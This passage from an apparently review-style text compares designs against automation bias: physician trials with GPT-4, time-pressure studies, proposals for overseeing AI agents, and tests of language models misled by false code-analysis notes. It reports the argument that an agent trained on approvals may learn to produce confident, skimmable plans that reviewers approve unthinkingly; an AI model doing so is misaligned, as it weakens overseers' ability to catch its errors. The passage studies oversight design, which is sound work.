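A randomised trial with a language model also found little difference overall. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US physicians worked on difficult written cases with a customised GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after seeing its opinion. The difference between the groups' final scores was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored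 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. Answering first took longer, 688 seconds per case compared with 631, but this difference was not significant.

The model alone scored 87%, so any procedure that led physicians to follow it closely would probably have produced high scores. The researchers planted no errors in its advice. The trial therefore gives some reason to present a strong model's opinion first, but it can't show which order protects patients better when the model is wrong.

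The transcripts also showed a problem with using a model for a second opinion. Physicians who answered first had to paste their answers into the chat with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but Everett and colleagues saw signs that the answers influenced its analysis. A designer could prevent this by sending the model the case alone and adding the physician's answer later.

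Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should make the decisions, with AI giving a second opinion and another person or a committee settling disagreements, but they did not test this. The radiographer and her aid disagreed in 38 of 100 cases, which is a lot for a third person to settle. That person would never see the six cases in which both were wrong.

### Time and selective friction

Moving away from an anchor takes effort, and people in a hurry may stop too soon. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) applies this to AI, arguing that wrong recommendations do more damage when people lack the time to adjust. The pathologists' greater reliance on their AI during a countdown is consistent with this argument, though the countdown didn't make harmful switches more frequent.

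In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues treat time as a resource that a designer can divide among decisions. They ran one online experiment to study how different time limits affect anchoring and another to test a strategy for allocating time. Their approach draws on work that describes ending deliberation early as a rational trade-off between time and accuracy. On that view, telling people to think harder helps little unless they also have time to do so.

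Giving everyone extra time on every decision is expensive. Suppose a 30-second wait had the full benefit that Buçinca and colleagues found for their three designs together, which was 19 more right answers for every 100 wrong recommendations:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Decisions per extra right answer | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 / (0.25 × 0.19) ≈ 21 | About 11 minutes |
| 2% | 1 / (0.02 × 0.19) ≈ 263 | About 2 hours 12 minutes |

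This leaves out any harm to the use of right advice.

Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using the most effective forcing functions only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. That requires predicting which cases those are, for example from the AI's confidence. A poor prediction could mislead people just as a badly calibrated confidence display could.

### The 2026 proposals

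Two recent papers propose adding friction but don't test it in trials. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend reflection machines, which are meant to make people reflect on a recommendation, and defeaters, and they expect both tools to reduce automation bias. In philosophy, a defeater is a reason to give up a belief or to doubt the grounds for it. For the accountant with the home-office question, a defeater might be a note that the tax rule covers only the self-employed. That would give the accountant something specific to check, unlike the "Verify" prompt that failed in Skitka's simulator, but a person or system would first have to find the right objection.

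AI agents carry out many steps for a user and ask for approval along the way. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people get tired of approving requests and stop reading them. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve without much thought.

Some of their proposals resemble designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, such as having people record their own view before they see the agent's. Others include questions at high-stakes moments ("what evidence would change your mind?") and a required check before the agent does anything with serious consequences. They also want to reduce interruptions by letting the agent do low-risk work alone and group related changes for review. These aims partly conflict, because every added question is another interruption.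 A trial would have to count the errors people catch over a whole working day, including those in steps they no longer see.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output. If a reviewer misses one, the employer could give them a break, a different task or more training. A single miss would be weak evidence of a problem, though, because someone who catches 90% of planted errors has about an 88% chance of missing at least one of the first 20 (1 − 0.9^20).

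Another proposal is to monitor whether people spend less time on reviews while still approving as much. That could indicate fatigue, but people also get faster as they learn what to look for. The researchers acknowledge that employers could misuse such records to judge staff, and that a measure becomes less useful once people start working towards it.

### When a language model uses the tool

*Trusting the Tool* describes tests of similar measures on language models that look for security flaws in code. The models received notes from an analysis program, some of them deliberately false. With false notes that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws that some models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because they led the models to look for the check and find it.

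Having a model judge the code before it saw the notes raised accuracy by only five points when the notes gave false reassurance, though it did make true notes more useful. Checking each note against the code in a separate step and then showing the model which notes were wrong worked better. In a test on new code, when the notes gave false reassurance, this method raised the share of flaws that one model found from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but the difference was not significant.

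An instruction to treat reassuring notes as claims to verify at first produced an even larger gain, of 18 points. On new code, the gain fell to 7 points and was no longer significant. Gains in the trials with people could also shrink on retesting, since researchers have often tested a design only once. Language models also don't get bored or resent delays, so these results are at most a source of ideas for trials with people.

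### The designs compared

| Design | Mechanism | Effect with wrong advice | Effect with right advice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, after a first answer or after a wait (Buçinca and colleagues) | Gives people a chance to think before they see the advice | People followed it 48% of the time instead of 64% | About 5 points fewer correct answers, by a rough estimate | More complex to use; 30 seconds per decision in the waiting design |
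| Judge first, then confirm or change the AI's rating (Agudo and colleagues) | Makes the person's own view the first anchor | Better first judgements, but no significant gain in final accuracy | No comparison of final decisions | One extra judgement per case |
| Diagnose first, then see the AI (Cabitza and colleagues) | Same | No separate accuracy figures | No separate figures; overall accuracy 14 to 20 points lower than AI-first on heart tracings, with little difference on knee scans without heatmaps | One extra diagnosis per case |
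| Diagnose first, then discuss with a language model (Everett and colleagues) | Compares two opinions, though the model's may not be independent | No separate figures | No separate figures; overall score 82%, against 85% for AI-first (not significant) | About a minute more per case (not significant) |
| Reflection machines and defeaters (Jovchevski and colleagues) | Prompt reflection or supply a reason for doubt | Untested | Untested | Unknown |
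| Questions, required checks and planted errors for people overseeing agents (Mitchell and colleagues) | Keep people alert and reveal when they are not | Untested for this use | Untested for this use | Interruptions; risk of workplace surveillance |
| Separate check of each note, for language models (*Trusting the Tool*) | Tests each claim before the model relies on it | 12 points more flaws found by one model; 6 by another (not significant) | No change for one model; 5 points fewer flaws found by the other (not significant) | Twice as many calls to the model |
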